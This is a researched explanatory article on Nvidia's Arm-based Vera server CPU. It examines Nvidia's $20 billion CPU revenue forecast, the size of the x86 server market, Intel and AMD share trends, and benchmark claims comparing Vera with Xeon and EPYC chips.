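# Nvidia's Vera and the threat to Intel's and AMD's x86 server CPUs

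## What does a server CPU do, and who supplied them before Nvidia's push?

A server CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and ordinary programs on a data center computer. Intel, with its Xeon chips, and AMD, with its EPYC chips, have long dominated this business. Both use the x86 instruction set, or machine language. Nvidia grew large by selling GPUs, which do many simple calculations in parallel and handle most of the computation in training and running AI models. Its new server CPU, Vera, uses a rival instruction set that Arm licenses to chip designers. In May 2026, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the company could see nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue that year. Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU* compares that figure with an x86 server CPU market of around $30 billion.

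That money could come out of Intel's and AMD's sales, or AI could be enlarging the market for all three companies. To tell which is happening, readers need to know what server CPUs do and who sold them before Vera.

### CPUs, GPUs and the two jobs in an AI data center

A server CPU has from a few dozen to a few hundred cores, each of which runs a program one step at a time. It is well suited to code with many decisions, where the next step depends on the result of the last. Most of the code behind web pages, databases and business applications is like this. Software can also divide one CPU among many customers, giving each what looks like a separate computer. This is called virtualization, and it made cloud computing possible. According to *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026), cloud computing was the main source of growth in server CPU sales through the 2010s.

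An AI model mostly multiplies matrices, which are large grids of numbers. This work splits into many small sums that do not depend on each other, so a GPU with thousands of simple arithmetic units finishes far sooner than a CPU with a few dozen. Wong and Patel estimate that CPUs are 100 to 1,000 times worse than GPUs at this work in both speed and efficiency. Intel added matrix circuits to Xeon, but AI work still went to GPUs, and from 2023 cloud companies shifted their spending to GPUs while server CPU revenue stagnated.

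GPUs still need a host CPU (also called a head node CPU), which sits in the same system, manages them and keeps them supplied with data. Nvidia pairs one Vera with two of its Rubin GPUs, and AMD pairs one of its 2026 EPYC chips with four of its own GPUs. If the host falls behind, the much more expensive GPUs sit idle, so designers give it fast cores, large caches and quick links to memory. The number of host CPUs sold follows the number of AI systems sold.

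A standalone CPU goes into a server or rack without GPUs. Standalone CPUs are the traditional business of Intel and AMD, and they run nearly everything on the internet that is not AI. AI developers also increasingly use them to prepare training data and to run the code that models write. Wong and Patel describe a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage that supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster at Microsoft's "Fairwater" site, which serves OpenAI. AMD (2026) divides its standalone business into general-purpose servers and "sandboxes", which are servers where AI agents work. Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps, calling tools as they go.

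Intel and AMD sell CPUs for both jobs, so Nvidia can displace an x86 chip in either. A customer who buys an Nvidia system with the CPU built in has chosen the GPU first, while one who buys standalone CPUs compares Vera directly with Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC and has to check whether existing programs will run on Vera.

### Why an x86 program does not run on Arm

An instruction set is the list of basic operations a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, together with the pattern of bits that stands for each. Programmers usually write source code in a language like C++, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for one particular set. An Arm chip can't directly run a program compiled for x86, even if it is as capable as an x86 chip.

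Engineers can get around this by recompiling the source code for Arm or by using a binary translator, software that converts the compiled x86 instructions into Arm ones. Translation helps when the source code is missing, but recompiling is more likely to produce fast code, and translators tend to be temporary. Apple, which moved its Macs from x86 to Arm, will phase out its translator in 2027.

Google did not use translation when it began running its internal software on both x86 and Arm chips. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) examined the 38,156 changes that Google's engineers made for the move. Of these, 84% were to build and configuration files, which list what to compile and where to run it, and only about 1% adapted program code, though the teams had expected a huge rewrite. The problems in the code were mostly small: instructions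 that exist only on x86, tests that required exactly equal results from decimal arithmetic, and mistakes in how cores share memory, which x86 hides. By October 2025 Google had ported about 30,000 of its more than 100,000 software packages.

Google is unusually well placed to move its software to Arm because it keeps billions of lines of its own source code in one repository, with automatic tests and tools that can change thousands of files at once. A bank or hospital that runs purchased software has to wait for each vendor to release an Arm version, and Wong and Patel find that such customers move much more slowly than the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. The x86 instruction set therefore gives Intel and AMD some protection, mostly outside the biggest cloud companies.

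### How AMD took share from Intel

For most of the last decade, the threat to Intel came from AMD, another x86 company. AMD had sold server chips successfully in the 2000s but had almost disappeared from data centers by the mid-2010s. It returned in 2017 with the first EPYC processor. According to Wong and Patel, AMD's small design team could make only one piece of silicon for both desktop and server chips, so it put four copies in one package. This gave EPYC 32 cores, compared with Intel's 28. Intel mocked it as glued-together desktop chips. The criticism was partly fair, because performance suffered whenever data had to move between the pieces.

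The second EPYC, in 2019, reorganized the pieces around a central hub and reached 64 cores while Intel was still at 28. Small pieces are easier to manufacture without defects, and AMD could offer many different products by varying the number in each package. Meanwhile, Intel's Sapphire Rapids generation, which early roadmaps had planned for 2021, slipped to early 2023.

Market share figures usually come from Mercury Research, which tracks processor shipments. It reports each supplier's share of the chips shipped (unit share) and of the money spent on them (revenue share). Intel had 97% of x86 server CPUs on both measures in early 2019, according to Khan's *Intel Server & Client CPU Market Share Has Seen A Huge Drop*. By the last quarter of 2025, AMD had 28.8% of units and 41.3% of revenue, up from 25.7% and 36.4% a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*.

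Tom's Hardware's *AMD rockets past 35% market share in desktop PC market* gives the common explanation for the large gap between AMD's two shares, which is that AMD sells more expensive chips. The mix of customers also matters, because hyperscalers get steep discounts that ordinary companies do not. The Next Platform's *The Server Recession Ends, And Both Intel And AMD Won* notes that AMD's revenue benefited as more ordinary companies bought EPYC.

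However, price seems to explain the smaller part of the gap between AMD's revenue share and its unit share. Taken at face value, the shares for late 2025 imply that AMD's average server chip brought in about 74% more than Intel's. But Mercury's average selling prices (ASPs, or revenue divided by chips sold) for the companies' main server lines in 2025 were about $1,325 for EPYC and $1,125 for Xeon SP, a difference of only 18%.

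Most of the remainder probably comes from what Mercury counts. Its server total includes processors for networking and storage equipment as well as EPYC and Xeon SP. *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD had 34.5% of the full count in the second quarter of 2026, but 46.4% of EPYC and Xeon SP alone. In the first quarter of 2025, the figures were 27.2% and 35.9%, according to GIXtools' *Survey*. If essentially all of AMD's server chips are EPYCs, roughly a quarter of all x86 "server CPUs" are cheap Intel products other than Xeon SP, which lower AMD's unit share but barely affect its revenue share.

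### How large was the market in 2025?

The same difference in scope complicates estimates of the market's size. Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, told Tom's Hardware that Intel and AMD shipped nearly 20 million EPYC and Xeon SP chips in 2025. Multiplying that figure by the average prices does not give $30 billion. The calculation below splits the 20 million using AMD's 35.9% share from early that year.

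| 2025, approximate | EPYC | Xeon SP | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips shipped | 7.2 million | 12.8 million | 20 million |
| Average selling price | $1,325 | $1,125 | $1,200 |
| Revenue | $9.5 billion | $14.4 billion | $24 billion |

AMD's share rose during the year, but raising it to 40% adds only about $0.2 billion to the total.

The networking and storage chips could account for the missing $6 billion only if Mercury leaves them out of its revenue shares. There were perhaps 6 million of these chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* supports that number. It gives 8.13 million x86 server CPUs for the third quarter of 2026, up by more than 20% on the year, which suggests something like 26 or 27 million for the whole of 2025. To fill the gap, the networking and storage chips would have to sell for nearly $1,000 each, not much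 less than a mainstream Xeon. If Mercury counted that revenue, AMD's revenue share would be about 32%, well below what Mercury reported at any point in late 2024 or 2025 for which there are figures.

Other evidence also points to a smaller market. The Next Platform's *AMD* (2025) estimated EPYC sales for the year at about $9.3 billion, close to the figure in the table. Intel's Data Center and AI division (DCAI), which sells Xeon and some other chips, took in $16.8 billion. Even if all of that had come from CPUs, the two companies' sales would total only about $26 billion. AMD's estimate of the 2025 data center CPU market is about the same.

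So the sources are inconsistent, and $30 billion looks too high. A figure between $24 billion and $26 billion fits better. The difference affects how large a newcomer with $20 billion of revenue would be by comparison.

The Next Platform estimates that CPUs for AI servers made up around $8.2 billion of this spending in 2025, close to a third. Sales of CPUs for general-purpose servers fell from 2022, dropped faster in 2024, and recovered in 2025 as companies replaced aging machines. Without AI servers, the total market would have shrunk in the years before 2025. McCarron said that in the fourth quarter of 2025 Intel's server shipments grew at nearly double the seasonal average and AMD's at more than triple. Intel ran down its stock of server chips, and Wong and Patel reported in February 2026 that it was looking to raise prices. Vera was thus heading into a CPU shortage, in which a new supplier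 can sell many chips before it takes an order that Intel or AMD could have filled.

### The Arm suppliers before Vera

Arm chips already made up 13.2% of server CPU sales in early 2025, by Mercury's estimate. Most of the companies behind them compete with Intel and AMD indirectly. Amazon (Graviton), Microsoft (Cobalt) and Google (Axion) design CPUs for their own clouds and rent out computing time on them. They don't sell these chips to other data centers, but each one can replace an x86 chip they would otherwise have bought. Amazon, the first of the three to do this, bought a chip design team, Annapurna Labs, started from Arm's ready-made core designs, and paid the manufacturers directly instead of buying Xeons. During the pandemic it discounted Graviton2 heavily to persuade customers to port their programs.

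Selling Arm server CPUs on the open market had gone badly. Ampere Computing tried it with Oracle as its main partner. Its first big product arrived when most software did not yet run on Arm, and its next one was late. Oracle's purchases fell from $48 million in fiscal 2023 to $3 million a year later, according to Wong and Patel. The Japanese investor SoftBank bought Ampere in 2025.

Nvidia entered the server CPU business as a GPU maker. Nvidia (2021) announced Grace, its first data center CPU, in April of that year, for supercomputers and giant AI models. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Grace Next-Gen Arm CPU Delivers 10x Performance Lift* (2021) reported that Nvidia said Grace was not meant to compete head-to-head with Xeon and EPYC. Grace systems were delayed from the first half of 2023 to the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Comments on Grace CPU Delay, Teases Sampling Silicon*.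 In May 2023 Nvidia (2023) put Grace Hopper, a "superchip" that joins one Grace to one GPU, into full production.

Grace's main attraction was its link to the GPU, which carries up to 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as the standard connection at the time. This lets the GPU use the CPU's memory almost as an extension of its own. Nvidia also offered a version with two Graces and no GPU, mainly for scientific computing, but most Graces were sold in superchips that combine them with GPUs. Mercury saw a "surge" of Grace in early 2025, which CRN's *‘Surge’ In Nvidia Grace CPUs Contributes To Record Arm Market Share Estimate* attributes to the GB200, a superchip in which one Grace serves two GPUs.

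Grace was less impressive as a general-purpose processor. A CPU core predicts which instructions will come next so it can start them early, but Grace's Arm-designed cores lose those predictions when a program's code is spread too widely through memory. Nvidia's tuning guide describes speedups of 50% for large applications after programmers rearrange the code. Wong and Patel blame this weakness for slowing AI work on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Nvidia replaced Arm's cores with its own design in Vera.

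## What did Nvidia claim in May 2026, and what do its figures count?

Nvidia's forecast for CPU sales grew quickly in the first months of 2026. As a first step, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg in an interview posted on January 26 that the company would sell Vera as a standalone product as well as alongside its GPUs (Jacobs, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's Vera CPU will challenge Xeon and Epyc*). Nvidia had already settled Vera's main specifications: 88 cores of its own design, each able to run two instruction streams at once, and up to 1.5 terabytes of memory.

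Nvidia (2026) launched the chip on March 16 at GTC, its developer conference, and advertised it as 50% faster and twice as efficient as traditional CPUs. Huang's ambitions for it still sounded fairly modest. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia will only produce one 88 core Vera CPU model*, he expected CPUs to become a billion-dollar business and said Nvidia had never thought it would sell them on their own.

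Nvidia gave a far larger forecast nine weeks later, on May 20. During the *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress told analysts that Vera opened "a brand new $200 billion TAM". A TAM, or total addressable market, is a seller's estimate of all the yearly spending its product could compete for. She also said Nvidia had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year", which would set it up to become the world's leading CPU supplier. "This year" meant Nvidia's fiscal 2027, which ends in late January 2027 and roughly matches calendar 2026.

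Vera had barely begun to ship. Nvidia executive Ian Buck handed over the first systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle at about this time, according to heise online's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider*.

### Standalone chips or all chips?

Huang listed four uses of Vera on the call. Nvidia builds it into Vera Rubin systems as the host CPU and sells it as a standalone CPU. Nvidia also combines Vera with its ConnectX-9 network adapter and storage software, and offers a similar combination for security, with software that isolates customers' programs and data from one another.

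A standalone Vera competes directly with Xeon and EPYC, while a Vera in a Vera Rubin system comes with the GPUs. Intel and AMD don't lose an existing sale when a Vera Rubin system replaces an older Grace-based system, but they do lose a sale if the customer would otherwise have bought GPUs with an x86 host. So it matters a great deal which of these Vera chips the $20 billion includes.

Nvidia's two top executives described the $20 billion differently on the same call. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked whether it covered only standalone Veras or also the ones in Vera Rubin. Huang replied that it was for standalone CPUs, which seems to conflict with Kress's "total CPU revenue". Some outlets used Huang's description. For example, Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Become The Worlds Leading CPU Supplier* reported that the figure was just for standalone chips.

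Huang seems to have misspoken. Ranasinghe (2026), in *Nvidia Expects $20Bn Revenue From CPU Server Sales*, reports that Kress told Yahoo Finance the next day that standalone CPUs and those in Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems could together bring in $20 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia later gave the same clarification. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress again spoke of "total server CPUs".

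If the $20 billion covers only standalone chips, production would also need to rise very steeply. At analysts' estimated price for Vera, $20 billion equals 4 million chips. Nvidia would have had to sell that many standalone Veras within about eight months of the first deliveries, on top of the millions of CPUs going into its GPU systems.

So the $20 billion covers both Grace and Vera, whether sold with GPUs or without them. Nvidia also forecasts $1 trillion in revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin systems between 2025 and the end of 2027. Huang said on the May call that the trillion excludes standalone Veras, but it presumably includes the CPUs inside GPU systems, so adding the $20 billion to it would count those CPUs twice.

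The $200 billion probably covers a narrower range of chips than the $20 billion. Kress called it a market that Nvidia had "never addressed before", but Nvidia had been selling Grace with GPUs since 2023. Her description makes more sense if the $200 billion is for standalone CPUs, especially those that run AI agents. Her remark in August that Vera "as a stand-alone product" expands Nvidia's market also suggests this. If so, dividing $20 billion by $200 billion to get a 10% market share would be a mistake, because the $20 billion includes many chips outside that market.

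The $200 billion figure is a forecast of what AI agents will need, not the size of the market in May. Kress gave no year or breakdown for it, and it is about eight times what customers spent on x86 server CPUs in 2025. Other forecasters' numbers vary widely.

### Four million chips at $5,000

Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the Vera in a GPU system. Tom's Hardware cites leaked Morgan Stanley estimates that hyperscalers will pay about $5,000 for each Vera in a VR200 NVL72, a rack-sized Vera Rubin machine. At that price, $20 billion in revenue would require sales of 4 million chips. Mercury's Dean McCarron thought this was achievable. He estimated that the GB300 and Rubin machines due in fiscal 2027 would already use almost as many CPUs, so the forecast implied "some moderate upside" to shipments.

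The 4 million CPUs McCarron described include Graces as well as Veras, because the GB300 contains a Grace, but the article's headline calls them all Veras. Grace seems to be much cheaper than Vera. Kress said in August that Grace had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous twelve months, and Nvidia (2026) put total Grace shipments at nearly 2.5 million by the end of May. If 1.5 million to 2.5 million Graces account for that $5 billion, each brought in roughly $2,000 to $3,300.

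This allows a rough estimate of how much of the $20 billion is left for standalone chips. The table shows the estimate if Nvidia puts 4 million CPUs into GPU systems during the year, at different levels of average revenue recorded for each.

| Average revenue per CPU in a GPU system | Revenue from 4 million of them | Left for standalone CPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,500 (close to Grace) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
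| $3,750 (an even mix of Grace and Vera) | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| $5,000 (all Vera) | $20 billion | nothing |

The last row can't be right, since Nvidia was already shipping standalone chips. The first is unlikely because it allows for almost no Vera Rubin systems. About $5 billion seems a reasonable guess for the part that competes directly with Xeon and EPYC, but it is very uncertain. For example, if Nvidia put only 3.5 million CPUs into GPU systems, the middle row would leave nearly $7 billion.

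Nvidia's record with Grace also suggests that standalone sales are the smaller part. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*, Buck gives only the rough count in the title. Because a server can hold more than one Grace, these servers could account for anywhere from less than a tenth to perhaps two-fifths of all the Graces shipped.

### Who decides what a bundled CPU costs?

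The $5,000 is less reliable than an ordinary chip price because Nvidia could choose how to divide a module's price between the CPU and the GPUs. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 for a module with one CPU and two GPUs. Nvidia could attribute $5,000 to the CPU and the rest to the GPUs, or it could attribute $10,000 to the CPU and double its CPU revenue. The customer would have little reason to object, since the total price is the same.

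McCarron told Tom's Hardware that reaching $20 billion "really just comes down to customer demand and pricing/revenue allocation". Huang said on the May call that Nvidia prices the Veras in its GPU systems and that "they're properly priced".

A small change in how Nvidia divides revenue between GPUs and CPUs would have a big effect on its CPU figure, because the company is so large. Its revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, plus its forecast for the fourth, comes to about $424 billion. Moving 1% of that from GPUs to CPUs would add about $4 billion to CPU revenue, or a fifth of the CPU forecast. There is no evidence that Nvidia has done this, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because Nvidia breaks down its data center revenue by type of customer, and into computing and networking, with no separate line for CPUs.

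Standalone sales are a better test of price, since the buyer can compare Vera with a Xeon or an EPYC. But Nvidia sells some standalone Veras in whole racks, and Kress did not say on the May call whether CPU revenue from a rack includes its memory and networking. The average prices for Xeon and EPYC are for the processors alone, so they may not be directly comparable with Nvidia's figures.

### Testing the "two-thirds" headline

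According to the Tom's Hardware headline, Nvidia is capturing two-thirds of the x86 server CPU market from Intel and AMD. The article calculates that share by dividing Nvidia's $20 billion by an x86 market of around $30 billion. McCarron called the $20 billion realistic but did not mention two-thirds in the remarks quoted in the article.

The division doesn't give a market share, because Grace and Vera are Arm chips and none of their revenue is part of the x86 market. Nvidia's share of a combined market would be 40%, or $20 billion out of a total of $50 billion that includes Nvidia's own $20 billion. That total still leaves out the Arm chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google make for themselves, which have no market price.

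"Capturing" is also the wrong word for much of the $20 billion, because it implies that Intel and AMD would otherwise have earned the money. That is doubtful for the Graces and Veras in Nvidia's own GPU systems, and at least $5 billion a year of the total is existing Grace revenue.

The article also compares Nvidia's forecast for 2026 with x86 sales from 2025, and Intel's sales rose sharply in between. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*, puts Intel's projected data center revenue for 2026 at $27.1 billion, mostly from CPUs. That would be about 60% more than the $16.8 billion of 2025. The projection relies on Intel's forecast that these sales would grow by a mid-teens percentage from the third quarter to the fourth. On these numbers, Nvidia would finish the year behind Intel in CPU sales unless more than a quarter of Intel's data center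 revenue came from other products.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. Its last row uses Intel's projected 2026 revenue and keeps AMD's EPYC sales at their 2025 level of about $9.5 billion.

| x86 sales used for comparison | x86 revenue | Nvidia's share of the combined total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, Tom's Hardware's figure | $30 billion | 40% |
| 2025, based on Mercury's chip counts and prices | $24 billion | 45% |
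| 2026, with no growth at AMD | $36.6 billion | 35% |

AMD's server sales grew in 2026, which would lower the last figure, while Intel's non-CPU products raise it a little. If Nvidia reaches its $20 billion, the best estimate of its share of the combined market is probably about a third.

Nvidia's share of chips is much smaller. Four million Nvidia CPUs would be 17% of the combined total if added to the nearly 20 million EPYC and Xeon SP chips of 2025. The difference comes from price, since $5,000 is about four times the average for an x86 server chip. At x86 prices, Nvidia's 4 million CPUs would bring in only about $5 billion. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia because Vera is a large chip and the x86 averages include many smaller, cheaper ones.

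Kress's phrase "world-leading CPU supplier" also needs qualifying, because it could only be true of servers. Intel also earned $32.2 billion from its PC business in 2025, according to heise online, and Nvidia had hardly entered that market.

### The forecast since May

On Nvidia's August call, Kress raised the longer-term forecast, saying that the company expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. This would make Nvidia "one of the world's leading server CPU suppliers", a more cautious claim than the one in May.

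Nvidia also slightly changed how it described the $20 billion. In May Kress had spoken of revenue, but in August Nvidia said it continued to see "demand for approximately $20 billion" of server CPUs. Demand becomes revenue only if Nvidia can make and deliver the chips, and Kress said on the same call that the company was short of supply. Nvidia expected its total revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, although customers' own forecasts implied that it could double.

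Production shipments of Vera Rubin began only in August, so most of the $20 billion had to come late in the year, as McCarron had predicted. Even if Nvidia had earned all of Grace's $5 billion and a little more from the first Veras in the first half of fiscal 2027, it would still have needed nearly $15 billion from CPUs in the second half.

Nvidia's third-quarter results, published on November 17, don't show whether it was on course. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reported that Huang had resigned on November 12, so by the time of the results Kress was also interim chief executive. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), she describes "very strong demand for Vera" and again expects total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, but gives no dollar figure for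 CPUs in the current year.

The $20 billion in that article's title is one quarter's revenue from the whole Rubin platform, including GPUs, and is separate from the CPU forecast. It was less than a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, so most of Nvidia's GPU systems that quarter were older generations with Grace or x86 CPUs. Nvidia would therefore probably need a very large fourth quarter to reach $20 billion of CPU revenue by the end of January 2027. If it does, "more than double" means over $40 billion the following year, well above the $27.1 billion projected for Intel's whole data center business in 2026.

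## Is Vera faster than Intel's and AMD's server chips?

Buyers of standalone CPUs can choose between Vera and x86 chips, so part of Nvidia's forecast depends on how well Vera performs. Vera's cores are faster than those in the x86 chips that Intel and AMD were selling when it launched, though only modestly faster than AMD's fastest. But Vera has 88 cores, while AMD's newest server chip, Venice, has up to 256 and does about twice as much work.

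Nearly all the published figures come from Nvidia or AMD, and both companies chose comparisons that suited them.

### Nvidia's design choices

Nvidia designed Vera's cores itself and calls them Olympus. Engineers can make a core faster by raising its clock speed or by having it complete more instructions per clock cycle, and Nvidia mostly chose the second approach. Olympus can decode ten instructions per cycle, compared with eight for the cores in EPYC Turin, AMD's 2024 generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*.

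A wide core like this is only useful if instructions and data arrive in time. Programs constantly branch, or jump to different code depending on a result, and Grace predicted these jumps poorly. Olympus has larger tables for recording branches and a "neural" predictor for those that are hard to predict.

Vera's Olympus core also fetches data early. When a program has to look up one item to find the address of the next, most chips can't request the second item until the first arrives. Olympus learns the pattern and requests the second item ahead of time. Nvidia's July 2026 white paper, reproduced in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, reports that Vera runs PageRank, a program that follows links in this way, 2.6 times as fast as AMD's Turin. The drawback is that fewer cores fit on a chip, because each one is what ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* calls "simply massive".

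Nvidia put all 88 of Vera's cores on a single piece of silicon, called a die. AMD spreads the cores of a large Turin over as many as 16 dies, so data often has to cross a central hub to get from one die to another. Nvidia measured delays between Vera's cores that were up to 50% lower than on an x86 chip, and fairly even across the die. Each Vera also appears to software as a single pool of cores and memory, while a large x86 server with two chips can appear as up to 32 pools. A program slows down if its data is in a different pool from the cores running it.

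But putting all the cores on a single die leaves Nvidia little room to add more. Wong and Patel describe Vera's main die as about as large as chipmaking equipment can print. Five smaller dies handle memory and connections to other devices. Nvidia enables up to 88 of the main die's 91 cores, so a few defects don't ruin the chip. Nvidia sells only the 88-core version, whereas AMD offers many core counts.

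AI agents may not benefit much from Vera's single die. ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* points out that an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code, usually needs one to four cores. These fit inside one of Turin's eight-core groups, where delays between cores are already short. A single die helps more when dozens of cores share data, but a program that needs more than Vera's 88 cores has to spread across two Veras, and the link between them is slower than the links inside an EPYC.

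Each Vera core can run two threads, or instruction streams, for a total of 176. Intel and AMD have offered two threads per core for years. A single thread often leaves parts of the core idle while it waits for memory, and a second thread can use them. In ServeTheHome's tests, the second thread raised a Turin core's output by about 32%. Each thread then runs at about two-thirds of the speed it would reach alone, though this varies with what the other thread is doing.

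Nvidia's version, spatial multithreading, gives each thread its own share of the core's circuits. This makes a busy thread less likely to slow the other, which is useful when the two belong to different agents or customers. However, circuits reserved for a thread that isn't busy could sit idle, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether the other thread can use them. Each Olympus core is wide enough that half of it can still do a reasonable amount of work.

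Finally, Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory more common in mobile devices, instead of the usual DDR5. It delivers up to 1.2 terabytes per second, about twice the bandwidth of a Turin chip. Nvidia says a full set of modules uses 30 to 40 watts, while DDR5 can use well over 100. A Vera can hold at most 1.5 terabytes of this memory, and anyone who needs more has to attach it through a slower connection. Venice also soon overtook Vera in bandwidth, reaching 1.6 terabytes per second with a faster kind of DDR5.

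### One fast agent or many agents at once?

Nvidia favored fast cores because of how agents work. An agent alternates between GPUs, which run the model, and CPUs, which run its code or search a database. Nvidia argues that many of these steps are sequential, so a faster core shortens the task, while extra cores would sit idle until the current step finished. A task can switch between GPU and CPU hundreds of times, according to Shrout's *Nvidia is challenging 20 years of datacenter CPU design*.

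A faster core shortens a single agent's task, but the benefit depends on how much of the task runs on the CPU. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with four seconds on the GPU and one on the CPU, for a total of 500 seconds. A core that is 1.5 times as fast cuts the CPU time from 100 seconds to 67, so the task takes 467 seconds, or 7% less. If the CPU had accounted for half of the 500 seconds, the faster core would have cut the total by 17%.

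Data centers run thousands of agents at once, though, and these usually don't have to wait for each other's results. If 20,000 agents need a core at the same moment and a rack has only 10,000 cores, half of them have to wait or share. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) argues that customers should look at how much work a whole rack can do, because the racks they buy have limited power, cooling and space.

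Core speed matters more than total throughput when a person is waiting for an answer or a GPU would otherwise be idle. Throughput can matter more when training a model on a large batch of coding exercises. A chip with three times as many cores, each a quarter slower, would finish the batch in less than half the time if there were enough exercises to keep every core busy.

Nvidia has partly conceded that agents don't need a special kind of CPU. When Shrout asked its team what separated an "agentic CPU" from a very good data center CPU, they agreed that the label was wrong. But they argued that agents create and close sandboxes far more often than older software does, and put constant pressure on memory.

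### Where 1.5 and 1.8 come from

Nvidia first claimed a 50% speed advantage for Vera in March. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* (2026) reported this as performance per sandbox against "x86 competitors", without naming a chip. At the Computex trade show in June, Huang promised that Vera would complete tasks 1.8 times as fast as x86 CPUs, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia touts adoption for Vera CPU from world’s tech leaders* (2026). In August Nvidia (2026) made the weaker claim of "up to 1.8x faster per-core performance".

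The July white paper contains the most detailed test behind these numbers. Nvidia used SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of programs for measuring processors, to compare a server with two Vera chips to one with two EPYC 9755s, which are 128-core Turin chips. For each of 14 programs, including compilers, a database and a chess engine, Nvidia ran a copy on every thread and measured the total work done.

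The Vera server scored 925 and the EPYC server 898, so they were almost level. Vera's advantage is per core, where it scored 5.3 to the EPYC's 3.5, or 1.5 times as much. That ratio is a fair summary of Nvidia's own test. The 1.8 figure is Nvidia's best result on four kinds of work that it considers closest to what agents do, such as running Python and compiling code.

ServeTheHome objects to comparing Vera with the EPYC 9755. Chip makers lower clock speeds as they add cores, to limit power use, and the EPYC 9755 runs 10% to 28% slower than Turin chips with 96 or 64 cores. For buyers who want fast cores, AMD sells the 64-core EPYC 9575F. Its official SPEC results are 4.8 to 5.0 per core, which reduces Vera's lead to 6–10%.

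The compiler also affects the result. Nvidia used the free compiler GCC for both chips, whereas companies usually submit official results with compilers and settings tuned for their own processors. Nvidia's score for the EPYC 9755 was about 16% below the official one, which must therefore be above 1,000 and ahead of Vera's 925. But comparing a tuned AMD score with an untuned Vera score is unfair to Nvidia. If GCC lowers the EPYC 9575F's score by a similar proportion, Vera's lead per core is about 25%. Vera's real advantage over AMD's fastest 2024 chip is probably between those figures.

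### The Phoronix test

In the first outside test of Vera, published on May 26, the chip was on average 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P, 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F and 63% faster than Grace. The test, *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* (Larabel, 2026), appeared on Phoronix, a website that reviews hardware running Linux. The averages come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*.

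The test was only partly independent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*, it took place at Nvidia's headquarters and was limited to the kinds of work Nvidia was targeting. Larabel ran familiar benchmarks, including compiling, compression, Python, Java and databases, but only a small part of Phoronix's usual set. Very large wins in a few tests, such as the ClickHouse database and one of the Java tests, raised Vera's average, but it did not win most of the tests outright.

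These tests also seem to favor chips with fewer, faster cores. The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores and the EPYC 9575F has 64, yet the two averages imply that the EPYC beat the Xeon by about 40%. AMD's cores are faster than Intel's, but Wong and Patel estimate that it takes 96 of AMD's Turin cores to match the Xeon's 128, so many of the tests probably left much of the Xeon idle. The 55% is good evidence that Vera runs ordinary programs quickly, but it doesn't mean that a fully loaded Vera does 55% more work than a fully loaded Xeon.

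Vera also did well in at least one test that can use many cores. Nvidia reports that a single Vera compiled the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, in 20 seconds, the fastest time in Phoronix's comparison. Per core, Vera was twice as fast as a 128-core x86 chip. Vera has only 88 cores, so the whole chip was almost 40% faster.

Nvidia has also released results from customers, which Shrout lists. The AI search company Perplexity finished coding jobs 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on its existing Xeons. DeepInfra, which runs AI models for other companies, could support 1.6 times as many agents at once on Vera as on Granite Rapids, the Xeon generation that includes the 6980P. In the New York Stock Exchange's test of data-streaming software, the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed was one-sixth as long on Vera as on Turin.

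The largest speedup was sevenfold, on an agent workload at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the Xeons in that comparison were in a supercomputer that launched in early 2023. These results come from real programs, so they are more informative than some benchmarks. However, Nvidia supplied them, and it is less likely to present customers' disappointing results.

### Is Vera twice as efficient?

Nvidia's claim of twice the performance per watt is harder to check, because Phoronix could not measure power. The chips' power ratings allow a rough estimate. Vera is rated at up to 450 watts, and its memory adds about 40. The EPYC 9755 and Xeon 6980P are each rated at 500 watts, and a full set of memory adds at least 100.

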